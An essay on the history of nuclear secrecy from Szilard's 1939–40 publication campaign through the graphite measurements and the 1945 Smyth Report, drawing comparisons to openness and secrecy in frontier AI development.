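# Nuclear secrecy and AI openness: what nuclear history shows about public knowledge, deterrence and proliferation

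## What can be kept secret, and the argument for telling the public

Nuclear secrecy consists of the laws, rules and habits that governments use to control what people may know about nuclear weapons and reactors. Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret privately in 1939, and the United States Army took over that secrecy in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it permanent law and created the category of Restricted Data. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) explains that the category covers all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that explodes in them and using that material for power, no matter who writes it down or where they work. Such information is secret from the start, before any official has looked at it.

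Scientists, officials and journalists have long argued about what to tell the public. Public explanation means telling people outside a project what a technology does, what harm it can cause and what choices it presents, without telling them how to build it.

A similar argument is now under way about artificial intelligence, which is often compared to the bomb. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, and kept only those that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations. The studies cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Those writing about the early years disagree about secrecy. Grace gives the physicists'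 attempts at silence some credit for making colleagues aware of where their research could lead, while Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. By contrast, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), published soon after the review, treats the Atomic Energy Act as "a ready precedent" for restricting sensitive AI research.

### How a fission bomb works

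A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 or plutonium-239 atom, the nucleus can break in two, releasing energy and one or more neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small piece of metal, most of the neutrons escape through the surface and the process dies out. At a certain size, called the critical mass, the reaction sustains itself, and above that size each round of splitting sets off a larger one. If every split caused two more, some eighty rounds would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium, and they would take about a millionth of a second. A bomb has to bring the material past the threshold before the heat blows it apart. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, as in a gun. The Nagasaki bomb used explosives to squeeze a sphere of plutonium from all sides.

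The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes the shortage of fissile material as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. Fissile material is enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, and it does not occur in nature in usable form. Mined uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is typically 90 percent or more. Nearly all the rest of mined uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction. Both are forms of the same element and behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by a weight difference of little more than one percent. Plutonium is made in reactors, where neutrons turn some of the uranium into it. It is easier to separate chemically because it is a different element, but the used fuel is so radioactive that chemists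 must work by remote control behind heavy shielding.

The Manhattan Project spent far more on producing bomb materials than on designing bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through the end of 1945 at about $1.58 billion for Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and $74 million for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), an American research institute, judged that most states could by then draw up a blueprint for an early type of bomb, although a reliable weapon would still take a technical team with special facilities. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wanted post-war controls to focus more on materials than on documents (Wilson 2021, *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*), but Congress chose to guard the documents.

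### How a frontier AI model is made

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Like nearly all current models, it is a neural network, a program made of layers of connected simple units. The strengths of these connections are the model's weights, which it learns through training. Developers run a vast number of examples through the network, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce each error.

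The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect data from across the internet and filter it. In pre-training, which lasts weeks or months, they run the data through the network on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the network in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, or answers to mathematical problems that a computer can check. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It takes computing power, data, methods and skilled people. The chips that provide the computing power are the closest equivalent to fissile material, because they are physical objects from a small number of suppliers. Several of the studies in Hatz's review propose controlling them for that reason.

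The finished model is harder to compare with anything nuclear. Its weights are a file of numbers, and whoever has the file can run the model and alter it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Others keep the file on their own computers and let customers send requests to the model. Even then, some of the capability can get out through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, but the method cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

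In AI, companies hold most of the secrets, often for commercial reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, test and protect most advanced models, and least about models that companies use only internally.

### Five kinds of knowledge

Talk of "the secret" of a technology lumps together several things that spread in different ways.

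| Kind of knowledge | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| That a thing is possible | The news from Hiroshima that a fission bomb works | The news in 2025 that models had solved olympiad mathematics at gold-medal level |
| Basic principles | A chain reaction in uranium-235 releases energy | A network can learn from examples by adjusting its weights |
| Design information: knowledge that helps someone build the thing | Drawings of a bomb, or process details of an enrichment plant | Training code and the exact mixture of training data |
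| Tacit knowledge: skill gained by practice and hard to pass on in writing | A designer's sense of which small change will spoil a weapon | An engineer's sense of why a long training run is going wrong |
| Hazard information: knowledge of the harm a technology does or could do | Fallout measurements, or a reactor's known faults | Test results on whether a model could help a novice make a weapon |

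The first public use of a technology reveals that it is possible. According to Shapin, the biggest secret of the Manhattan Project was that an atomic bomb could exist, and the destruction of Hiroshima revealed it. Many physicists on both sides of the war had thought a fission weapon was impossible or would take too many resources in wartime. The basic principles were never much of a secret, since the discovery of fission was public knowledge before the project began. Censors mostly handle design information. The historian Alex Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that the deletions he manages to reconstruct are usually dull, such as the size of a nozzle to a tenth of a millimetre.

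Tacit knowledge limits how useful a stolen document is. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*, define it as knowledge that nobody has made explicit, and that perhaps nobody can. Physicists underrated it at the start. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, according to an article in The Independent, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes a later case that roughly tests how much tacit knowledge matters. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, whose designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing. The designers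 were also trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so a lack of tacit knowledge may not fully explain the failures. Dennis also reports that turning an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer takes about ten years, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, suggested that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented.

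Sometimes, though, the skill can be built into a machine or code. Dennis mentions a method for copying DNA that once depended on one gifted technician in each laboratory and is now done by a machine. Wellerstein gave D'Agostino the extreme example of a computer virus, whose written code is already the finished technology. A model's weights are close to that, because someone who downloads them needs computers and some competence to run the model, but very little of the skill that went into training it.

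Information about hazards is useful to different people than information about weapon design. A family living downwind of a test site can use fallout measurements but has no use for the dimensions of the bomb. With AI, the tests that matter are often about misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers have released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Anyone deciding how to regulate those models would want to know what the tests found.

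### The argument for public explanation

An early version of the argument opens the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project. Responsibility for the nation's policy rests on its citizens, wrote the physicist Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, and they "can discharge such responsibilities wisely only if they are informed". He did not expect the average citizen to follow how a bomb works. He expected scientists and engineers to understand it and explain to the rest what it could do. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

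1. Voters, legislators and other governments decide part of what happens with the technology.
2. They decide better if they know what it does.
3. Experts can tell them this without handing over a recipe.
4. The gain from better decisions outweighs the help that the telling gives to rivals.

How much voters and legislators decide depends partly on whether anyone tells them there is a decision to make. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, counted seven members of Congress who officially knew about the bomb as it neared completion. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom Shapin quotes, concluded in 1953 that "elite rule is an inevitable by-product of secrecy." The premise is therefore a claim about who ought to decide as well as who does. It is plainer for other governments, which choose whether to start their own programmes and whether to sign treaties, whatever the leading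 country would like.

The claim that knowledge improves decisions is plausible but hard to prove. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* reports that under President Truman, top officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, did not know how large the American stockpile was becoming and considered few ways of controlling it. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that secrecy also kept people from discussing matters already in print, because they assumed they could not get the real facts, and he believes this affected the number and types of weapons the country built. His belief depends on what would have happened with less secrecy, and informed voters might have asked for more bombs. Wilson raises a different doubt, pointing out that disclosures did little to disrupt the nuclear system after the Cold War, when the government admitted to unannounced nuclear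 tests and to radiation experiments on patients who had not given informed consent.

The claim that experts can explain nuclear weapons without telling people how to build them rests on the distinction between the five kinds of knowledge. An expert can describe a bomb's effects and the principle behind it while leaving out the drawings, and a reader who learns a little too much still has no plutonium or experience. Wellerstein thinks this leaves experts a lot of room to explain. He told D'Agostino that when countries sought nuclear weapons, their success or failure usually depended less on information that someone could write down than on politics, cost, treaties and sabotage.

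Arthur Kantrowitz took the boldest position on whether the gains from openness outweigh the losses. In a 1989 essay, which *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness* discusses, he defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions" and argued that over time it makes a country technically stronger than its secretive rivals. If he was right, openness would bring a military gain as well as better public decisions. Otherwise, the better decisions have to be weighed against a rival's faster progress, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

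### The case for secrecy

Defenders of secrecy can draw on *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which catalogues the ways true information can do harm. Bostrom points out that merely demonstrating that something works can make imitation more likely, and that a well-prepared developer may need only the general idea. According to Dennis, President Roosevelt authorised large-scale research on an atomic bomb only after a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that a weapon might be feasible within a reasonable time. A government that learned this from a rival's announcement would not need its own inquiry. Bostrom also warns that repeating known facts can be harmful, because a public debate about the worst vulnerabilities shortens the search for someone choosing among many ways to do damage. This warning applies to information about hazards, which advocates of explanation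 most want to release.

Telling the public may also start or speed up a race. American officials kept the hydrogen bomb programme secret because they feared that disclosure would speed up Soviet work, but in November 1949 a senator revealed it on live television while calling for tighter secrecy. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by critics of secrecy, also held back material on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Wellerstein's interpretation, which he gave to D'Agostino, is that its editors wanted both openness and an end to the arms race, doubted that publishing would serve both, and chose what seemed safer. Opponents of this argument reply that ignorance also starts races. The Manhattan Project began as a race against a German bomb programme, but Dennis observes that only one side was racing.

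Explaining how a technology works can come close to giving a recipe for it, especially when the design is short. Shapin quotes Wellerstein's remark that the central idea of the hydrogen bomb "could be given away on the back of a napkin". American law's division between dangerous weapons knowledge and safe civilian knowledge also proved unstable, in Wilson's summary, because peaceful technology could so easily serve military ends. Officials can reveal information by trying to enforce such distinctions. When physicists without access to secrets began writing popular articles on how to make an atom bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission could not censor them without confirming that they contained something real, and approving them would have seemed to vouch for their contents, so it settled on "no comment". Similarly, Bostrom points out that clumsy suppression can show an adversary which ideas are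 valuable.

The most modest claim for secrecy is that it gives diplomats more time. Wellerstein, who doubts the value of much of the system, told D'Agostino that this is not a crazy argument, since missing information could make a bomb programme slower or more expensive, although evidence for the effect is hard to establish. Individual secrets are also easy to defend. Releasing a technical detail usually brings a small benefit and might, at worst, help a hostile state, so an official can nearly always justify waiting a few more years. Wellerstein objects to the sum of such decisions, which keeps so much secret that nuclear policy is beyond ordinary discussion. But he grants that disclosure is permanent, while withheld information can be released later. The *Bulletin* could still publish what it had held back. Likewise, a company that withholds a model's weights can release them next year,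 but it cannot recall them once strangers have copied the file.

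## The physicists who tried to stop publishing on fission, 1939–1940

Enrico Fermi, who led the building of the first nuclear reactor, said that physicists, not generals or security officers, had started nuclear secrecy, and that Leo Szilard was mostly responsible. *Physics Today* printed the remark in 1955, after Fermi's death, and Mark and Scher (2025) quote it in *Governing AI R&D*.

Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who fled Nazi Germany in 1933. That year, before anyone had discovered fission, he thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that scientists share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. The historian Spencer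 Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), explains that they suspected Szilard wanted the patent for money and thought the chain reaction unworkable, as it was with the mechanisms he then had in mind.

### The appeal of 1939 and the French refusal

News of fission reached New York in January 1939, and Szilard saw that uranium might be the element he had been looking for. Nobody yet knew whether a splitting nucleus released neutrons, or how many. Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, doubted there would be enough neutrons for a chain reaction. When Szilard suggested secrecy, he answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions.

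On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was one of the few able to test whether fission releases neutrons. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and promised to cable if physicists in New York agreed to withhold results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. When no cable had come after several weeks, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

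The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently and estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When he learned of the French article, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

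Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who knew Halban well, then cabled him a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who discovered what first, but editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile, authors would circulate manuscripts among cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

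The French cabled back in early April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the news agency Science Service had already reported on the Washington group's neutrons. Szilard replied that those neutrons emerged seconds after fission and were harmless, and he asked them again not to publish. Joliot-Curie answered, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now".

Weart sets out several reasons that members of the group later gave for refusing. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and they were right about the kind they imagined, which would have used tons of natural uranium. They were more interested in nuclear power, and feared they would struggle to get money for it if rivals published first. Joliot-Curie also believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The group doubted, too, that manuscripts passing between laboratories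 in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. After the refusal, George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Americans published too.

### What the French papers set off

On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain, George P. Thomson decided to warn his government and begin experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), the Germans held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April and started a secret project in the War Office immediately afterwards. Weart thinks the French work may also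 have prompted Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences, but he is less sure of this.

French silence would probably have delayed these programmes rather than prevented them. Ord reports that after the discovery of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. The Soviet physicists Georgi Flerov and Lev Rusinov also measured the neutrons for themselves, according to the *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. Knowing about the possibility was not enough to make a government act. In his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* of February 1941, Victor Maslov made a last attempt to persuade the Soviet leadership to start a military programme, despite strong criticism of the idea from leading scientists in Moscow.

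### The second attempt

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists continued to publish. Szilard, who had helped bring about a government committee on uranium, asked it to organise secrecy. At a meeting in April 1940, the only response came from an admiral attending as an observer, who suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

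Szilard had already started withholding papers. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper concluding that a reactor could probably work, and had asked the editor not to print it until further notice. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which would show whether a reactor could use graphite. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons in a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which proved to be the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard implied in his reply that an official system for withholding papers was already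 under way, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

Nobody had approached Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley in time. In the *Physical Review* of 15 June they announced that they had made element 93, later called neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step in the process Turner had described, although they had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. There is little evidence that the paper did much harm. Ord believes that the countries with most to gain overlooked it, and that Soviet physicists read it only three years later, after their spies had reported on plutonium. The German case is less clear because, by Ord's account, the Germans worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, a month after the paper appeared.

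The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin. He had argued for censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and had become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee members circulated the papers by post, released the harmless ones and sent the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley later submitted two letters on plutonium, and the *Physical Review* printed their findings in 1946. According to the accompanying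 note, reproduced in the review journal *Inference* (2021), the authors had "voluntarily withheld" the work until the end of the war.

### Did silence about graphite mislead Germany?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium-235, but absorbs very few of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce. German scientists rejected graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. Weart suggested that if Fermi had published his figure for carbon's neutron absorption, the course of the war might conceivably have changed. In their paper on restricting AI research, Mark and Scher quote a similar claim from a 2002 history by Arvin Quist.

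The German measurement came from Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg in January 1941. They put a neutron source inside a tightly packed sphere of graphite bricks made by Siemens and measured how far the neutrons spread. Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will absorb a neutron as an area, called a cross section. Bothe calculated it from this formula:

σₐ = 1 / (3 N² σₛ L²)

Here σₐ is the cross section for absorption, N is the number of atoms per unit volume, σₛ is the cross section for scattering (neutrons bouncing off nuclei), and L is the diffusion length, a measure of how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. Bothe found an L of 36 centimetres, which gave 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. He then burned some of it and estimated that impurities in the ash accounted for 1.7, leaving about 7.5 for carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that a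 reactor could tolerate no more than 7.8. With so little margin, Bothe concluded that graphite would not work unless the uranium was enriched. The modern value for carbon under these conditions is about 3.15.

Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known theorist, later blamed air between the bricks, because the nitrogen in air absorbs neutrons. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) tested this in a computer simulation of the experiment. One percent of air would have raised the graphite's absorption to 17.7 millibarns, far above what Bothe found. The main cause was boron, which absorbs neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as carbon does. A few months later, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found about seven boron atoms per million in the Siemens graphite, enough to more than double its absorption. Bothe had missed it because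 another laboratory had detected no boron in a similar sample, and because much of the boron escapes when graphite burns, in a way scientists did not fully understand until the 1950s. Bothe also used a scattering value (σₛ) of 4 barns instead of about 4.9. The formula divides by this value, so his absorption figure came out about a fifth too high.

Fermi had almost the same trouble in the same month. When he burned a sample of American graphite, the ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as the graphite's boron content implied. Szilard guessed that boron had escaped, but a physicist at National Carbon, which had measured the boron for him, rejected the idea for much the same reasons as Bothe. Fermi's scattering value was wrong too. His withheld 1940 figure for absorption, 3.0 millibarns, was close to the truth, but Park and colleagues think he almost certainly reached it through experimental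 errors. A repeat of the experiment in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns.

The Americans solved the problem with better raw material. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visited a Pennsylvania company that made graphite from a local petroleum coke with unusually little boron. Graphite from this coke brought a test assembly very close to a chain reaction in May 1942, and a larger manufacturer later produced even purer graphite for the first reactor, which ran in December. Siemens had used imported American coke until the supply stopped in January 1940, and later turned to poorer coke made from coal. In its February 1942 review, the German army recognised that boron had contaminated the sample, but still rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon "practically impossible to produce".

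Park and colleagues conclude that the Germans gave up graphite because of shortages and wartime priorities. Older accounts, and Ord's as recently as 2022, attribute the decision to a mistake the Germans never discovered. The army review is strong evidence against that view, because the army reviewers knew about the boron when they made their decision. Fermi's figure might still have encouraged the Germans to look for purer graphite in 1940, when they had more time. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small quantity then, but the Americans sought about 250 tons for their first large experiment. Ord also notes that Soviet physicists published good data on graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, apparently without anyone in Germany noticing.

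The silence may have done more to mislead Britain, an ally. French physicists who escaped there in 1940 favoured heavy water as a moderator, and the British followed them and dismissed carbon until the Americans corrected them.

### What Flerov read into the silence

Withholding papers also made the secret work easier to detect. Flerov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron, was in the Soviet armed forces when he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one. A 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books recounts the episode and describes the letter as unlikely to have made a difference by itself.

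The documents support that doubt. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of the institute where Flerov had worked, report that it is still unclear what happened to his original letters to the government, although one did reach the official responsible for wartime science. They also report that by October 1941 Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report on the military use of atomic energy. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's growing interest to such secret reports. Flerov's reasoning was sound, but the Soviet government therefore probably did not need it. A country without spies could have reached the same conclusion by reading the journals, and Ord is unsure whether the Americans had any realistic way to prevent that.

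### How much Szilard achieved, and what restraint required

Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report*, she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across possible outcomes, but may have made little difference in the end because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The later work on graphite weakens the best-known example of a benefit, which makes it seem more likely that the campaign made little difference. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein gave more weight to the campaign's lasting effects, telling Grace that it got physicists thinking concretely about security and created a system of review that developed in stages into the Army's wartime secrecy.

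Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed fewer people to agree. Nearly all important American physics papers went through John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Szilard's 1939 plan had depended on laboratories in several countries, and one refusal was enough to end it. Breit also had the National Academy's support, whereas the French had heard only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

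Withholding a paper also meant giving up recognition, at least for a time. Szilard worried about young physicists who had not yet made a name, and suggested paying them extra not to publish. Breit's plan was to record the dates of their papers and publish them later, which cost nothing. But the war probably did more than either offer to change people's minds. As the German army was defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier, but that they were now "essentially on a war basis". The physicists who accepted censorship also thought it would be temporary, according to Wellerstein, and even the Army's planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

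## The Smyth Report of August 1945

By 1944 the leaders of the Manhattan Project were planning what to tell the public about the bomb. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a technical history of the project, which it had given to journalists the day before. It was later published as a book of more than 260 pages. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the head of physics at Princeton, wrote it and had worked on the project since 1941. The intended title was *Atomic Bombs*, but Groves thought those words too revealing to print in advance, so his staff planned to add them with a rubber stamp at the last moment. In the rush they stamped almost none of the copies. The long subtitle became the title, but people called it the Smyth Report. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, knows of no other case in which a government published the history of a secret weapon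 within days of first using it.

### Two reasons to publish

Vannevar Bush, who coordinated American war research, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted people outside the project to be able to judge what to do about the bomb. They expected the period between its first use and any law or treaty covering it to be dangerous. In September 1944 they wrote to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that once the weapons had been used "it will be essential to release to the public information about these bombs". The letter, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*, asked for a fairly detailed history that gave the essential science and credited individual scientists. Smyth was already working on one.

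General Groves wanted a report because he expected leaks. About 500,000 people had worked on the project, by Wellerstein's estimate, and many would soon leave and talk about it. When Groves had tried to ban all local news about Hanford, reporters had dug up a great deal. He found that they usually stopped looking once they were given a little information to publish. A published history would also show every worker what they were allowed to discuss. In his foreword to the *Smyth Report* (Smyth, 1945), Groves warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without authorisation faced "severe penalties under the Espionage Act". He also asked Smyth to name more people, because scientists who felt overlooked might reveal secrets while claiming credit for their work.

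Smyth later remarked that it was odd that those who wanted to reveal the most and those who wanted to reveal the least supported the same document. The British were harder to persuade. James Chadwick, who led their scientists in America, could not see why anyone would publish such a report. After meeting Groves and Conant, he accepted that one might be needed to protect "the really essential facts". On 9 August the Americans put the arguments on both sides to President Truman. By Bush's account, Truman stared at the ceiling, said "I regret that I have to make decisions such as this", and told them to release it. Britain published its own account of the science and of British work on the same day as the Americans, in H.M. Treasury's *Statements Relating to the Atomic Bomb* (1945).

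### What the rules let through

Smyth had originally meant to write the whole story first and let the censors cut it afterwards. In the spring of 1945 he, Groves and Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, agreed on rules for the cutting, which were the first criteria anyone had written for declassifying information about the bomb. To be included, information had to help readers understand the project as a whole, or be of real scientific interest and useful to American scientists. It also had to be safe to release, and any one of four grounds was enough:

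- competent scientists already knew it;
- they could work it out from what they knew and from the fact that the project had succeeded;
- it had no real bearing on producing bombs;
- a team of 15 scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The last ground depends on how much work a rival would need to rediscover the information. All four grounds favoured releasing nuclear physics, much of which had appeared in journals before the censorship of 1940. Most of the chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium did not qualify for release, because nobody without plutonium could repeat the work. Groves also excluded the engineering of the weapon, including implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, found that Oppenheimer's corrections to the Los Alamos chapter were almost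 entirely about material that the censors later removed. The published chapter more or less stops in April 1943, two years before the first test.

The report's treatment of uranium enrichment shows how the rules worked. One of the Oak Ridge plants used gaseous diffusion, which means turning uranium into a gas and pumping it through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. Smyth explained the principle and included some simple calculations. He left out how to make the barriers, and much about them is still secret. He also only hinted at how corrosive the gas is, though the builders had to coat the equipment with nickel to protect it. Wellerstein observes that an untrained reader could take the chapter for a detailed account because Smyth did not mark the gaps.

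Smyth's other example of an omission was the xenon effect at Hanford. When uranium atoms split, some of the fragments become a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons very strongly, and this almost prevented the plutonium reactors from running. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), he wrote that such facts were "of enormous value to men trying to build atomic weapons" but of little importance for understanding the project. His distinction is close to the one between design information and public explanation.

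The Smyth Report gave a lopsided history of the project. Hanford had used a fifth of the project's resources but got only two paragraphs, by Wellerstein's count. In August 1944 the physics divisions employed about 20 percent of the staff at Los Alamos, against 22 percent in chemistry and 28 percent in engineering and ordnance, yet the report dealt mostly with physicists. Chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years. Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose 2008 dissertation is the main study of the report, blamed both the security rules and Smyth's idea of which science was interesting. Wellerstein thinks historians have underrated the second cause, since physicists dominated the project's leadership. He rejects the historian Jimena Canales's theory that officials played down chemistry so that people would not associate the bomb with poison gas. He has seen no document that connects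 this worry with the drafting, and the reports of radiation sickness that alarmed Groves came after publication.

Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, calls the Smyth Report an intelligence operation meant to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. The physicist Frank von Hippel replied in the same magazine that the information was accurate and that the purpose was to show what was secret and what was not. Smyth's preface supports von Hippel, because it told readers that secrecy had affected both the content and the emphasis, an odd admission in a deception. Still, the slant away from engineering made it harder for citizens to judge how long the American monopoly would last, since most of the difficulty lay in the engineering.

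### The scientists' movement and the Act of 1946

An editor at McGraw-Hill found the manuscript dull and wanted a rewrite, so Smyth gave it to Princeton University Press. The first 60,000 copies, published in September, sold out in a day, according to Graham. The book stayed on the *New York Times* bestseller list until January 1946, and workers at Oak Ridge bought 8,000 copies. Smyth had written the report for scientists, and a group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb held seminars on the physics behind it and turned their notes into a book. They submitted the book in 1946, but security concerns delayed publication until 1948, and officials persuaded them to drop a discussion of implosion. Mark Goodman, whose father was the youngest of the group, told the story in a letter about Graham's article.

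Scientists who had worked on the bomb were already organising. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck had warned the government that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret indefinitely, and had predicted an arms race. Eugene Rabinowitch, the main author of the committee's report, later founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as a newsletter for the movement. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes the movement's groups, which included the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, the Association of Los Alamos Scientists and the Federation of American Scientists. They wanted civilian control of atomic research in the United States and some form of international control.

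The May-Johnson bill, which Truman asked Congress on 3 October 1945 to pass, brought them to Washington. It would have put atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers. Bush and Conant had asked for a public history so that people could debate the bomb, but they also wanted the government to decide what to release next. Fermi, Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer considered the bill acceptable, but many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge did not.

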